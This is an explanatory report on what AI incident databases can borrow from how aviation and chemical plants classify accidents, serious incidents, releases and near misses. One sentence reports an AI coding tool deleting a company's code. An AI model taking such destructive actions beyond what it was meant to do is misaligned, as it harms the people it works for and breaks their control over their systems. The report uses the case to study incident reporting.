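# What AI incident databases can learn from aviation and chemical-plant safety reporting

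## Why do builders of AI incident databases look to aviation and chemical plants?

An AI incident database is a lasting, searchable record of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public website that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Others include the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Builders of these databases point to industries that have recorded their failures for decades, above all civil aviation, and rarely present the idea as new. Chemical manufacturers have also recorded their failures for decades, but AI writers mention them far less.

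### Databases, reporting systems and investigations

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, described its intended users in *When AI Systems Fail* (2020), a post announcing the database on the website of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. One was a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" would bring up 40 reports, including incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them" and police arrested the user. The officer could learn from the reports that no technique then available ruled out such errors, and that clearly labelling the text as a machine translation would lower the risk. The database has since gained a wider range of users. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor mentions researchers, educators, labour activists and management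 consultants, as well as the Guardian, which used the database's analysis in a story about deepfake fraud.

A reporting system is the set of rules and channels by which people or firms tell someone about an event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the term only for formal arrangements in which information travels one way, from somebody who knows of an event to an institution responsible for oversight. That information may or may not become public. In an investigation, which comes later, someone with access to the evidence checks the report and works out the causes. In US aviation, several bodies share these jobs. NASA, for example, collects voluntary reports from pilots and other staff, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates.

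AI incident databases mostly just keep records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw their incidents from news articles. A journalist can often establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but seldom what the system's logs contain. Wei and Heim call the independent databases good first steps but say they often lack the information needed for safety learning. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting regimes that go beyond independent databases.

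### One fire, four vocabularies

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, uses a small cockpit fire to explain the difference between an incident and an accident. Aviation calls the event an incident if the crew puts the fire out at once, and an accident if the fire burns crew members while they are putting it out (formally, only if the burns are serious). The same fault may have started both fires, and a few seconds may have determined whether anyone was hurt. An industry that recorded only its accidents would lose much of what it could learn about the fault.

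A hazard is a condition that could lead to such an event, for example a worn cable behind the instrument panel. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The fire that the crew put out also fits this definition, although aviation classifies it as an "incident".

Writers on AI use the same words differently. The AI Incident Database counts harm and near harm alike as incidents. Wei and Heim do the same, but split incidents into near misses and "harm events". The OECD's definition of 2024 requires actual harm. Its experts had at first given near misses a class of their own and then folded them into hazards, because, as Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023), in *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, report, they saw no objective way to decide when an event had come close enough. Applied to the cockpit, the four vocabularies give these labels:

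| Vocabulary | Worn cable | Fire put out at once | Fire burns the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Hazard | Incident | Accident |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Incident | Incident |
| Wei and Heim | Hazard, or "situation" once the aircraft is in use | Near miss | Harm event |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |

So an "incident" in aviation is by definition less serious than an accident, while an AI incident database may count a death as an incident. Any comparison of the two counts has to allow for this difference.

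### The founding argument

McGregor began work on the database in late 2018. In 2020 he argued that mature industries such as aviation improve safety by collecting their real-world failures. AI systems already cause harm, he wrote, but nobody keeps a collective memory of it, so companies repeat the same mistakes in design, development and deployment. He thought a shared collection would help them stop. As evidence, he cited aviation's safety record, including a claimed 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, though several reports may cover the same incident. In *Tracking When AI Systems Fail* (2021), the Partnership on AI likewise wrote that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long kept such records for aviation, while the AI community had no systematic equivalent.

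The paper took from aviation the idea of a record that many companies share, that includes events in which nobody got hurt, and that is meant for prevention. According to *Defining an “AI Incident”*, a page on the AI Incident Database's site, the FAA's database indexes flight log data and expert investigations that cover both technical and human factors. An AI database that relies on press coverage lacks both kinds of evidence.

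McGregor's second model came from computer security. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known software weaknesses, each numbered so that vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents in the same way, and the mistranslated greeting is incident 72. But a CVE entry describes a weakness that may never have hurt anyone, like the worn cable in the cockpit example rather than the fire. A vendor can patch a security flaw, whereas Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself.

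The 2020 paper already acknowledged one large difference from aviation. Aircraft do one kind of thing in one kind of setting, but AI has no single operating context, so a database of its failures has to accept them from all contexts, including some nobody foresaw. McGregor (2026) illustrates the range with a recognition system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping software that defeated a bank's identity checks. These failures have almost no causes in common. Aviation also has settled definitions, while the editors of the AI Incident Database work from a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive.

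McGregor had expected companies and governments to add their own records, but eight years on he reports that this has largely not happened. He thinks companies hold back for legal reasons, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want a candid written account of how a product caused harm. The founding argument was that companies repeat one another's mistakes because nobody had built a place to record them. If McGregor is right, they may also repeat them because the people who know most about a failure have reasons not to write it down.

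### Chemical plants, the less used comparison

Aviation is still the standard comparison. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), on software that links new reports to known incidents, treats the FAA's and NASA's databases as the model. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance, draws its lessons from healthcare and aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies, and argues that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. For the OECD, Perset and colleagues collected definitions of "incident" from fields including aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and cybersecurity. They took none from the rules on chemical accidents, although the same document uses a hazardous chemical to explain the word "hazard".

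The clearest case is the review by Wei and Heim, who explain how they chose their industries. They drew 22 candidates from 11 earlier articles and kept those that met four conditions: public information about the reporting systems, good documentation, at least two kinds of reporting party, and a purpose other than emergency response. The nine that remained were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They excluded "oil or (petro)chemical", along with the car industry, shipping and space. They do not say which condition ruled out each industry, so the exclusion is not a judgment on the quality of chemical reporting. Although they did not study the chemical industry as a case, they name it among those with near-miss systems and reprint several official definitions of a chemical accident. Pesticides are chemicals, but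 the pesticide reporting they describe concerns people who use or consume a product, not the plant that makes it.

One exception is The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It names chemical manufacturing first among the industries with lessons to offer and finds that nobody has systematically brought those lessons into AI governance. It also recommends that leading AI companies adopt a Major Accident Prevention Policy, a document used in European chemical-safety law. Each company would name the catastrophes it considers possible and describe its management system for preventing them. The recommendations had support at the meeting, but not necessarily from every participant.

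Two definitions that Wei and Heim reprint suggest what chemical plants could add to the lessons from aviation. The FAA defines an aircraft accident partly by time, since it must happen between the moment someone boards intending to fly and the moment everyone has got off. The OECD defines a chemical accident by place and substance, as one that happens at a "hazardous installation" and involves hazardous substances. The danger at a chemical plant is present all day at a fixed site, whether or not anyone is working with the substances, and rule-makers have had to say which tanks, pipes and supporting equipment belong to the dangerous system.

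AI needs such rules for where to draw the line around a system, though the comparison with aviation alone doesn't show why. A flight starts with boarding and ends after landing, but a model that answers requests around the clock has no such limits. The wider system includes the data that shaped the model, the software that connects it to other programs, the permissions it was given and the people who check its output. Perset and colleagues already place hazards in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in the trained model. Wei and Heim report that an AI coding tool deleted a company's code. In such a case, an investigator who examines only the model will record that it made a bad decision, while one who examines the wider system may also record that somebody had given the tool the power to delete. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses often keep the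 firms involved from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say the fault lies outside its own part of the system.

### An argument in three steps

The case for borrowing from aviation and chemical plants is an argument by analogy: reporting helped make these industries safe, AI resembles them in the respects that matter, and so reporting will help make AI safe. Aviation's good safety record supports only the first step. Even that step needs evidence that reporting contributed, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

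The second step is harder to check. To support the comparison, Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, and they count general-purpose AI among these. They also note that near misses usually far outnumber harms. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI has a similar ratio, most of the lessons are in events that newspapers never report. But nobody knows the ratio for AI, because there is no widely adopted system for monitoring its near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

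The US railway regulator copied NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots and had NASA run the new scheme too. Only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew. Evidently, a reporting scheme that works in one industry may not work in a similar one, and AI is less similar to aviation than railways are.

Much therefore depends on which part of the practice builders of AI incident databases borrow. They have four choices to make: what counts as a reportable event, where the system ends, who reports and under what protection, and what happens after a report arrives. Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has turned into harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report. None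 of the seven settles where the system ends, although Wei and Heim rely on such a boundary when they define a safety incident by harm to something "external to the system".

Proposals for AI have often left even the more familiar choices open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on AI incident reporting against their seven dimensions and found that three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not discuss what would happen to a report after it was received.

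## How does aviation sort accidents, serious incidents and incidents?

Aviation's definitions come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that publishes common rules under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Member states write these rules into their own law, often with changes. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which covers investigations, sorts events into accidents, serious incidents and incidents. States must arrange an investigation of every accident and of every serious incident involving an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg, but they have no such duty for ordinary incidents.

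### Accidents

An accident must happen during a set period. For an aircraft with people on board, that period runs from boarding to getting off, as in the FAA's definition. For a drone, it runs from when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight until it has come to rest and its main propulsion is off. An event in that period is an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is seriously damaged, missing or inaccessible.

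An injury counts only if it results from being in the aircraft, touching any part of it (including a part that has come off) or being exposed to its jet blast. Natural illness, self-inflicted injuries, assaults and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the cabin and crew areas don't count. Serious injuries include any that requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week of the injury; any fracture other than a simple one of a finger, toe or nose; any damage to an internal organ; and second-degree burns. ICAO classifies an injury as fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident, but only to keep statistics uniform.

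Damage counts if it harms the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally require a major repair. The annex exempts damage that affects only a single engine, propellers, wing tips, tyres or landing gear doors, along with small dents in the skin. Under its guidance, an event is an accident if an engine falls off, even if nothing else breaks, but a wheels-up landing that scrapes the belly is not an accident if the aircraft can safely fly again after a quick patch. Insurers' figures don't determine whether an event is an accident, because an owner may write off an old aircraft as too expensive to repair after fairly light damage.

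A passenger breaking an ankle in turbulence therefore counts as an aircraft accident, but two full airliners missing each other by a few metres does not.

### Serious incidents

ICAO classes events like the near collision as "serious incidents", meaning incidents whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". The time window is the same as for accidents, and according to a note, the two classes differ only in the result. Any other event that affects or could affect the safety of operation is an incident.

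It is difficult to judge how probable an accident was when none happened. Annex 13 has long listed examples of serious incidents, such as take-offs from a runway already in use, a crew's emergency use of oxygen, and cockpit fires, even those the crew puts out. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022), some states treated the list as a checklist, although some of the examples did not always carry a high probability of an accident. ICAO therefore added a two-question test in 2020.

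Investigators first ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident. If not, they classify it as an incident. If so, they look for defences that had not failed, such as the crew and their training, air traffic control, alarms, backup systems, and the design of the aircraft and the airport. The event is still an incident if several remaining defences would all have had to fail for an accident to happen. It is a serious incident if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented an accident.

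The Australian investigators apply the test to engine failures. When the only engine of a small aircraft fails over a city or mountains, little remains to prevent damage and injury, so they classify the failure as a serious incident. They classify the same failure over an airfield as an incident. They also classify the failure of one of a jet's two engines in cruise as an incident, because the most credible consequence is a diversion to another airport.

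### The US list

US law takes a different approach to events without serious harm. Part 830 of the federal transport regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), sets out when aircraft operators must contact the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its definition of an accident closely follows ICAO's, with the same window from boarding to leaving and almost the same tests for injury and damage. One difference is that, if nobody dies or is seriously injured, the wreck of a drone counts as an accident only if the drone held an airworthiness certificate.

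Part 830 also defines an incident much as ICAO does, but it contains no test of how probable an accident was. It simply lists the "serious incidents" that an operator must notify immediately, even if nobody is hurt. They include:

- an in-flight fire, a collision in flight or a failure of the flight controls;
- a required crew member's inability to work because of injury or illness;
- the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays;
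- damage to property other than the aircraft of more than $25,000;
- on large aircraft, a sustained loss of power from two or more engines;
- an airline's landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway;
- a runway incursion (the presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be) that forces an airline or another crew to act at once to avoid a collision.

An operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the flight recordings and maintenance records, so investigators can still examine an event they first thought was minor.

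### The European list and score

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) uses the term "occurrence" for any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. This includes accidents and serious incidents, but also many much smaller events. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff have 72 hours to report the kinds of occurrence that the law names, and their employers have another 72 hours to pass the details on. Voluntary systems collect reports of other occurrences.

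The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the named kinds of occurrence in several annexes. They include any rejected take-off, any bird strike, hard landings, fatigue that might impair a crew, and any "actual or potential" runway incursion. The EU's central repository now holds about 2.3 million occurrences, according to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026). Nobody can study that many one by one, so the authorities need a way to find the dangerous ones.

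European aviation authorities use a common risk score set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). The score combines the worst accident an event was likely to lead to with how close the event came to that accident. By design, it does not count the event's actual outcome.

A letter gives the severity of the worst likely accident. X means more than 100 people could have died, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, I means one, and E means injuries but no deaths. The letter depends mainly on the type of accident and the size of the aircraft.

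A number from 0 to 9 gives the distance from the accident. The analyst works through eight barriers in a fixed order:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Awareness of the danger and action against it | 2 |
| Warning systems | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 |
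| Low energy (only for ground damage, runway excursions and injuries) | 1 |

The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to those of the later barriers that were still in place. The analyst leaves out earlier barriers because they failed to stop the event. The score is half the sum, rounded up. A score of 0 means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

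The letter and number together place the event in a red, yellow or green band and give it a value of *w* × 10^(6 − *n*), where *n* is the barrier score and *w* is 1 for X, 0.5 for S, 0.1 for M, 0.01 for I and 0.001 for E. Each step closer to the accident multiplies the value by ten. A near collision of large airliners scored X1 has a value of 100,000, the same as a small aircraft's crash scored M0. The regulation doesn't derive its weights from accident data, so the values are better suited to ranking events than to estimating how many people will die.

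### One runway, four endings

Suppose an airliner with 150 people on board is about to take off from a public airport, and a second airliner taxis onto the same runway by mistake. The control tower has a working alarm for such conflicts.

| Ending | ICAO | US Part 830 | European score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller sees the mistake and keeps the first aircraft waiting | Incident | Incident, no immediate notification | X4, yellow, value 100 |
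| The first aircraft is already at speed, and its crew brakes and stops a few metres short | Serious incident | Listed incident, notify at once | X1, red, value 100,000 |
| The crew brakes too late, and the aircraft clip wing tips without hurting anyone | Serious incident | Listed incident, notify at once | X1, red, value 100,000 |
| The aircraft collide at speed and more than 100 people die | Accident | Accident, notify at once and report within ten days | X0, red, value 1,000,000 |

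When the controller intervenes early, the barrier that stops the event is awareness of the danger (2). Adding the remaining barriers, which are the alarm (3), late recovery (1) and protections (1), gives a total of 7 and a score of 4. When the crew brakes just in time, at most late recovery and protections remain, so the score is 1. When the wing tips touch, only luck has limited the outcome, and the score is also 1.

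The wing-tip collision is not an accident under either the international or the US rules, because both exempt damage to wing tips. A harder impact that cracked a wing's main structure would make it an accident under both, even if nobody was hurt.

The systems can differ widely over a mild event such as the early ending. In the US, the airline need not notify the NTSB, since no crew had to act immediately to avoid a collision. In Europe, the same event is reportable and gets a score of intermediate risk. If the tower had no working alarm, the barrier sum would fall from 7 to 4 and the score would change to X2, which is red and has a hundred times the value. The aircraft would still have moved in the same way.

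Real cases often don't fit the categories neatly. Desjardin's *Identification of serious incidents*, training slides from ICAO's European office, describes an Airbus A320 taking off in Switzerland in poor visibility while a runway vehicle approached an intersection ahead. Swiss investigators classified the event as a serious incident.

### Outcomes, lists and judgements

An event can count under these rules because of its outcome, its presence on a list, or a judgement of its risk.

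Outcomes are the easiest to check, since a hospital record or a repair report is usually enough to classify an event. This makes them well suited to statistics and legal duties. But luck can decide the outcome, as in the runway event and the cockpit fire, so a count of accidents alone misses events where only luck prevented an accident.

A list catches many of these without anyone having to estimate a probability. Even a tired pilot can tell whether there was a fire. But a list covers only the events its drafters thought of, under the conditions they set. The runway entry in the eCFR applies to airlines at public airports on land, so it doesn't cover an identical near miss between two private aircraft. Lists also need updating, and the US government has amended this one four times since 1988. A longer list misses fewer events but takes more work, because somebody has to file, check and store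 a record of every rejected take-off.

Analysts who judge risk can pick out a dangerous event that is on no list and set aside a listed event that was harmless. This takes expert time and requires evidence that may not exist. The European scheme allows analysts to mark a barrier as "assumed" to have held or failed when they don't know. Whether a barrier held can change the classification. When two aircraft come too close in the air, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau would probably call this an incident if the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft gave the pilots instructions and the pilots followed them. It would be a serious incident if the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other and the controller noticed only at that moment.

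Countries also classify events differently. The Swiss investigation board (SUST)'s *Definition of a serious incident* lists engine failures and runway incursions as typical serious incidents. ICAO's examples include only the most severe runway incursions, and Australian investigators would call many engine failures ordinary incidents. Hong Kong's investigators, the AAIA, say they apply ICAO's two questions. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) gives the definition and a list of examples but not the two questions.

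This discretion may also let states investigate too few serious incidents. The Australian paper mentions a suggestion that states worldwide do so, based on the ratio of accident reports to serious-incident reports in ICAO's files. This evidence is indirect because nobody has independently counted the serious incidents that states should have investigated.

Australia uses ICAO's examples as the list of events that operators must report, and investigators then judge which of the reported events were serious incidents. Europe does the same on a larger scale, with its list of occurrences and its risk score. The person reporting only has to recognise an event, and people with more evidence and time judge how close it came to disaster. The list still needs a general clause for dangerous events it leaves out, and both Australia and Europe have one.

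Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, finds that aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biology have clear criteria for incidents and also count near misses. Ortega proposes a single definition of an AI incident that is meant to do both. Before release, each developer of a leading AI system would write down its argument that the system does not threaten national security. The developer would then report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This would cover kinds of near misses that are not on any list, but somebody would have to judge whether a particular event had weakened a claim, much as investigators now judge how many defences were left.

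### Why the counts do not add up

Aviation has a shared coding scheme for its records, called ADREP, as well as common definitions. When an investigation ends, the state sends ICAO a data report coded in ADREP that includes the class of the event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The shared codes and definitions should make it easier to combine the world's databases.

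Kolomiiets's FlightFinder corpus, released in November 2026, merges records from 128 sources into 279,485 occurrences. Each source has its own mandate and threshold for inclusion. The NTSB's database covers accidents and selected incidents, and the agency has removed minor cases from before 2001. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a private collection, covers only aircraft with at least six seats. The European repository includes events far less serious than accidents, but the public cannot see its individual records. The duty to investigate also varies. According to BEA's *Recueil textes reglementaires* (2024), a collection of legal texts from the French investigators, EU states have been allowed since 2018 to decline to investigate an event involving a drone, or an aircraft of 2,250 kg or less, if nobody died or was seriously injured.

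Merging the records created further distortions. Kolomiiets's software recognises only "accident", "incident" and "combat loss", and it files records with any other label, including "serious incident", as accidents. As a result, accidents make up 99.17% of the corpus, which Kolomiiets attributes to the software and not to aviation. When two countries classify the same event differently, the corpus keeps one class and discards the other. It also counts each aircraft separately, so the collision on the runway would appear as two occurrences. If both records gave the total deaths, adding them up would count every victim twice.

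Four NTSB files supply 60.8% of the records. The corpus assigns 45,305 of 52,329 occurrences in the 1970s to the United States, but only 536 of 34,838 in the 2010s. The US count fell this far because nearly all the records from the NTSB's current data feed have no country assigned in the corpus, not because American flying became that much safer.

To show how dangerous flying is, even a corrected total must be compared with exposure, the amount of flying done, which can be measured in flights or hours flown. Other agencies collect exposure figures under their own definitions, and the corpus contains none of these figures.

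## How do chemical plants sort releases, major accidents and near misses?

Chemical plants measure their safety mainly by counting losses of containment. The definition in API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) covers any unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment meant to hold it, such as a tank, a pipe or a rail car. (API is the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association of the US oil and gas industry.)

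The definition is broad. If a storage tank leaks, the plant has lost containment even when the dike, a wall around the tank, catches the whole spill. Releases of steam, hot water and nitrogen count too, because steam can scald and nitrogen can suffocate. A safety valve that opens as designed also causes a loss of containment, because nobody planned the release.

Aviation's definition of an accident starts from harm to people or the aircraft. In a chemical plant, staff first ask whether any material escaped, then how much and with what results. This also keeps ordinary workplace accidents out of the count. Under the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), a worker's fall from a ladder beside a reactor doesn't count unless a chemical release caused the fall. The guide comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body that the American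 Institute of Chemical Engineers set up in 1985.

### Releases: Tiers 1 and 2

API sorts events into four tiers in its Recommended Practice 754. It first published this standard in 2010 on the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, which had investigated a fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The top two tiers contain releases, Tier 3 contains near misses, and Tier 4 tracks weaknesses in the way people run the plant. The fourth edition, which API (2026) published in August, adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and refines the assessment of releases that don't catch fire. The quantities and dollar amounts below come from the third edition, published in 2021.

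A loss of containment belongs in Tier 1 if it has at least one of these consequences:

- an employee or contractor dies, or has an injury that prevents work on a later day;
- a member of the public dies or goes into hospital;
- officials tell the community to evacuate or take shelter, even as a precaution;
- a fire or explosion causes at least $100,000 of direct damage;
- the amount that escapes within any one hour reaches a threshold quantity.

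Tier 2 has lower thresholds. It includes events that cause a worker injury needing more than first aid or at least $2,500 in fire damage, and events that release a smaller quantity of material.

The threshold quantity depends on how dangerous the material is and where it escapes. These are some of the categories:

| Material | Tier 1, outdoors | Tier 2, outdoors | Tier 1, indoors | Tier 2, indoors |
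|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal if inhaled (most toxic class) | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Toxic if inhaled | 100 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | 5 kg |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| Highly flammable liquid | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| Strong acid | none | 1,000 kg | none | 500 kg |

The indoor thresholds are lower because walls confine the material, people are closer to it and they have fewer ways out.

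Suppose propane, a flammable gas, leaks from a pipe joint for an hour, doesn't catch fire and hurts nobody. The tier then depends on the amount:

| Amount released in the hour | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| 80 kg | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| 800 kg | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |

Injuries and the length of a leak can also change the tier. If the 20 kg leak ignites and a burned worker misses the next day's work, it becomes a Tier 1 event. If 800 kg leaks outdoors at a steady rate over ten hours, only 80 kg escapes in any one hour, so the event belongs in Tier 2. If nobody can tell how long a leak lasted, CCPS advises companies to assume one hour, which would make the 800 kg leak a Tier 1 event.

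If the 800 kg leaves through a pressure-relief system, such as a safety valve leading to a flare that burns it off, the release counts as Tier 1 only if it also has one of four effects: liquid falls back to the ground, the discharge creates a potential danger to people, staff have to evacuate or take shelter, or the authorities act to protect the public, for example by closing a road. Otherwise the company records only that something made the safety valve open, which is a Tier 3 event.

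Under the third edition, companies must also score the severity of each Tier 1 event, giving up to 27 points in each of five categories: injuries, fire damage, amount released, disruption to the community and environmental harm. A worker's death scores 9 points, and the death of a member of the public scores 27. The 800 kg propane leak would score one point, because it is less than three times the threshold. Unlike the European aviation score, this one depends on the actual outcome, so a gas cloud that narrowly missed a furnace can score as little as one that drifted over an empty field.

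To compare plants of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by the total hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 people work in a year. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in a million hours therefore has a rate of 0.4. Kolomiiets's merged aviation records lack an exposure figure like hours worked. API chose hours because companies already record them and they have some connection to harm. It judged other measures, such as the amount of material processed, to be worse compromises.

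Rates from different years may still not be comparable. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acid from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting moderate acids in either tier. CCPS notes that these changes may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of acid spilled. Raising the cost thresholds to account for inflation has a similar effect on the count of fires.

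### Near misses and discipline: Tiers 3 and 4

Tier 3 covers events that tested a plant's defences but did not reach Tier 2. They include small releases, operation outside safe limits, and any demand on a safety system, such as an automatic shutdown, whether or not the system works.

A near miss in this sense can also be a problem that staff discover, even if nothing has happened yet. CCPS gives the example of a rupture disc, a thin plate that should burst when the pressure gets too high, installed with its shipping cover still in place. Other examples are an emergency vent blocked by rust and a shutdown valve stuck open. In aviation, each of these would count as a hazard, like the worn cable behind the cockpit panel.

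A rise in Tier 3 reports may warn of a serious release, or it may show that staff have become better at noticing and reporting problems. CCPS considers an increase a good sign early in a reporting programme. It also advises companies to consider what could have happened, as well as what did, when deciding how thoroughly to investigate a near miss.

Tier 4 covers safety management rather than events. API suggests measures such as the share of safety actions completed, whether staff finish training on schedule, whether procedures are up to date, and how well the plant manages fatigue. A plant can do badly on all of these and still go years without a release.

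API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for publication but intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use. Plants differ so much in their equipment and alarms that comparing their near-miss counts would mean little. The public figures therefore mostly cover releases large or harmful enough for Tiers 1 and 2, and companies keep the early-warning data internal.

### Europe's major accidents

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) deals with a more serious class of event. It is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976. Article 3 defines a major accident as an event such as a large emission, fire or explosion that results from "uncontrolled developments" at a site covered by the directive. The event must involve a dangerous substance and seriously endanger health or the environment, immediately or later, but it need not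 hurt anyone.

Officials could disagree about what counts as serious danger, so the European Parliament and Council added numerical criteria in Annex VI. A member state must notify the European Commission of a major accident that meets any one of them:

- The fire, explosion or discharge involves at least 5% of the quantity that would put a site in the directive's upper tier, which has stricter duties.
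- One person dies, six people inside the site spend at least 24 hours in hospital, or one person outside it does.
- The accident makes homes outside the site unusable.
- People have to evacuate or stay indoors for more than two hours, and the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500.
- People lose drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours, and the same calculation gives at least 1,000.
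- Property damage reaches €2 million inside the site or €500,000 outside it.
- The accident does lasting damage to half a hectare of protected habitat or ten hectares of ordinary countryside, or significant damage to ten kilometres of river or one hectare of groundwater. Lakes, deltas and coasts have their own figures.
- An accident directly involving a dangerous substance has effects in another country.

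For liquefied flammable gases such as propane, the upper-tier quantity is 200 tonnes, so 5% is 10 tonnes. That is 20 times API's Tier 1 threshold for an outdoor release. The company would count the 800 kg leak as a Tier 1 event, but the government would have to notify the Commission only if the leak met another criterion. For example, it would be enough if 200 people had to stay indoors for three hours, a total of 600 person-hours.

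Under a separate clause, member states "should" also notify accidents and near misses below these numbers that they consider "of particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences. The clause contains no threshold, and each government decides which events qualify.

### What the European record holds

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists 87 published events for 2019 to 2022: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one that was neither. The Commission reports 22 major accidents a year, but that figure matches the yearly average for all 87 events. The 62 major accidents average 15.5 a year, or about 1.4 for every 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 sites the directive covers.

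Even this lower figure is provisional. The directive requires a report as soon as practicable and at most a year after the accident, but the European Commission says reporting can take from six months to two years. The Commission also leaves out cases still under investigation. It lists only six major accidents for 2022, compared with 24 for 2021, and late reports may explain much of the fall. The number of deaths is also uncertain. The Commission's text gives 40 for the four years, but the figures in its chart add up to 24, and it doesn't explain the difference.

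The European database contains more than two major accidents for every near miss. CCPS tells companies to expect the opposite pattern, with many more Tier 3 events than Tier 1 events, as in Wei and Heim's hospital example. Plants must have had many more near misses than the 24 in the database, so these are best read as a selection of cases that officials found instructive. Engineers can still learn something about causes from them, but nobody can use them to estimate how often plants come close to disaster.

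According to the European Environment Agency's *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)*, national authorities must report the class of the event and describe the installation, the substances, the causes, the consequences, the emergency response and the lessons learned. For each substance, the form has space for the quantity directly involved and the quantity potentially involved, so readers can see whether a small leak came from a full tank or a nearly empty one. Authorities can update the report as their analysis progresses and attach confidential files.

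The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the database until the end of 2025, and the European Environment Agency took over in January 2026. The Joint Research Centre's system stopped accepting reports in the last quarter of 2025 so that the agency could transfer the old records. Each country has to confirm that its records arrived intact before it can submit new ones. The required content of a report has not changed, so the transfer alone should not make new reports harder to compare with old ones, but it could delay reports of recent accidents.

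### Investigation and notification in the United States

US law separates the duty to investigate from the duty to notify. Paragraph (m) of the 1992 workplace safety standard for highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires an employer to investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The employer must start within 48 hours and include someone on the team who knows the process. The team writes a report with the contributing factors and its recommendations. The employer must act on the recommendations, discuss the report with the affected workers and keep it for five years.

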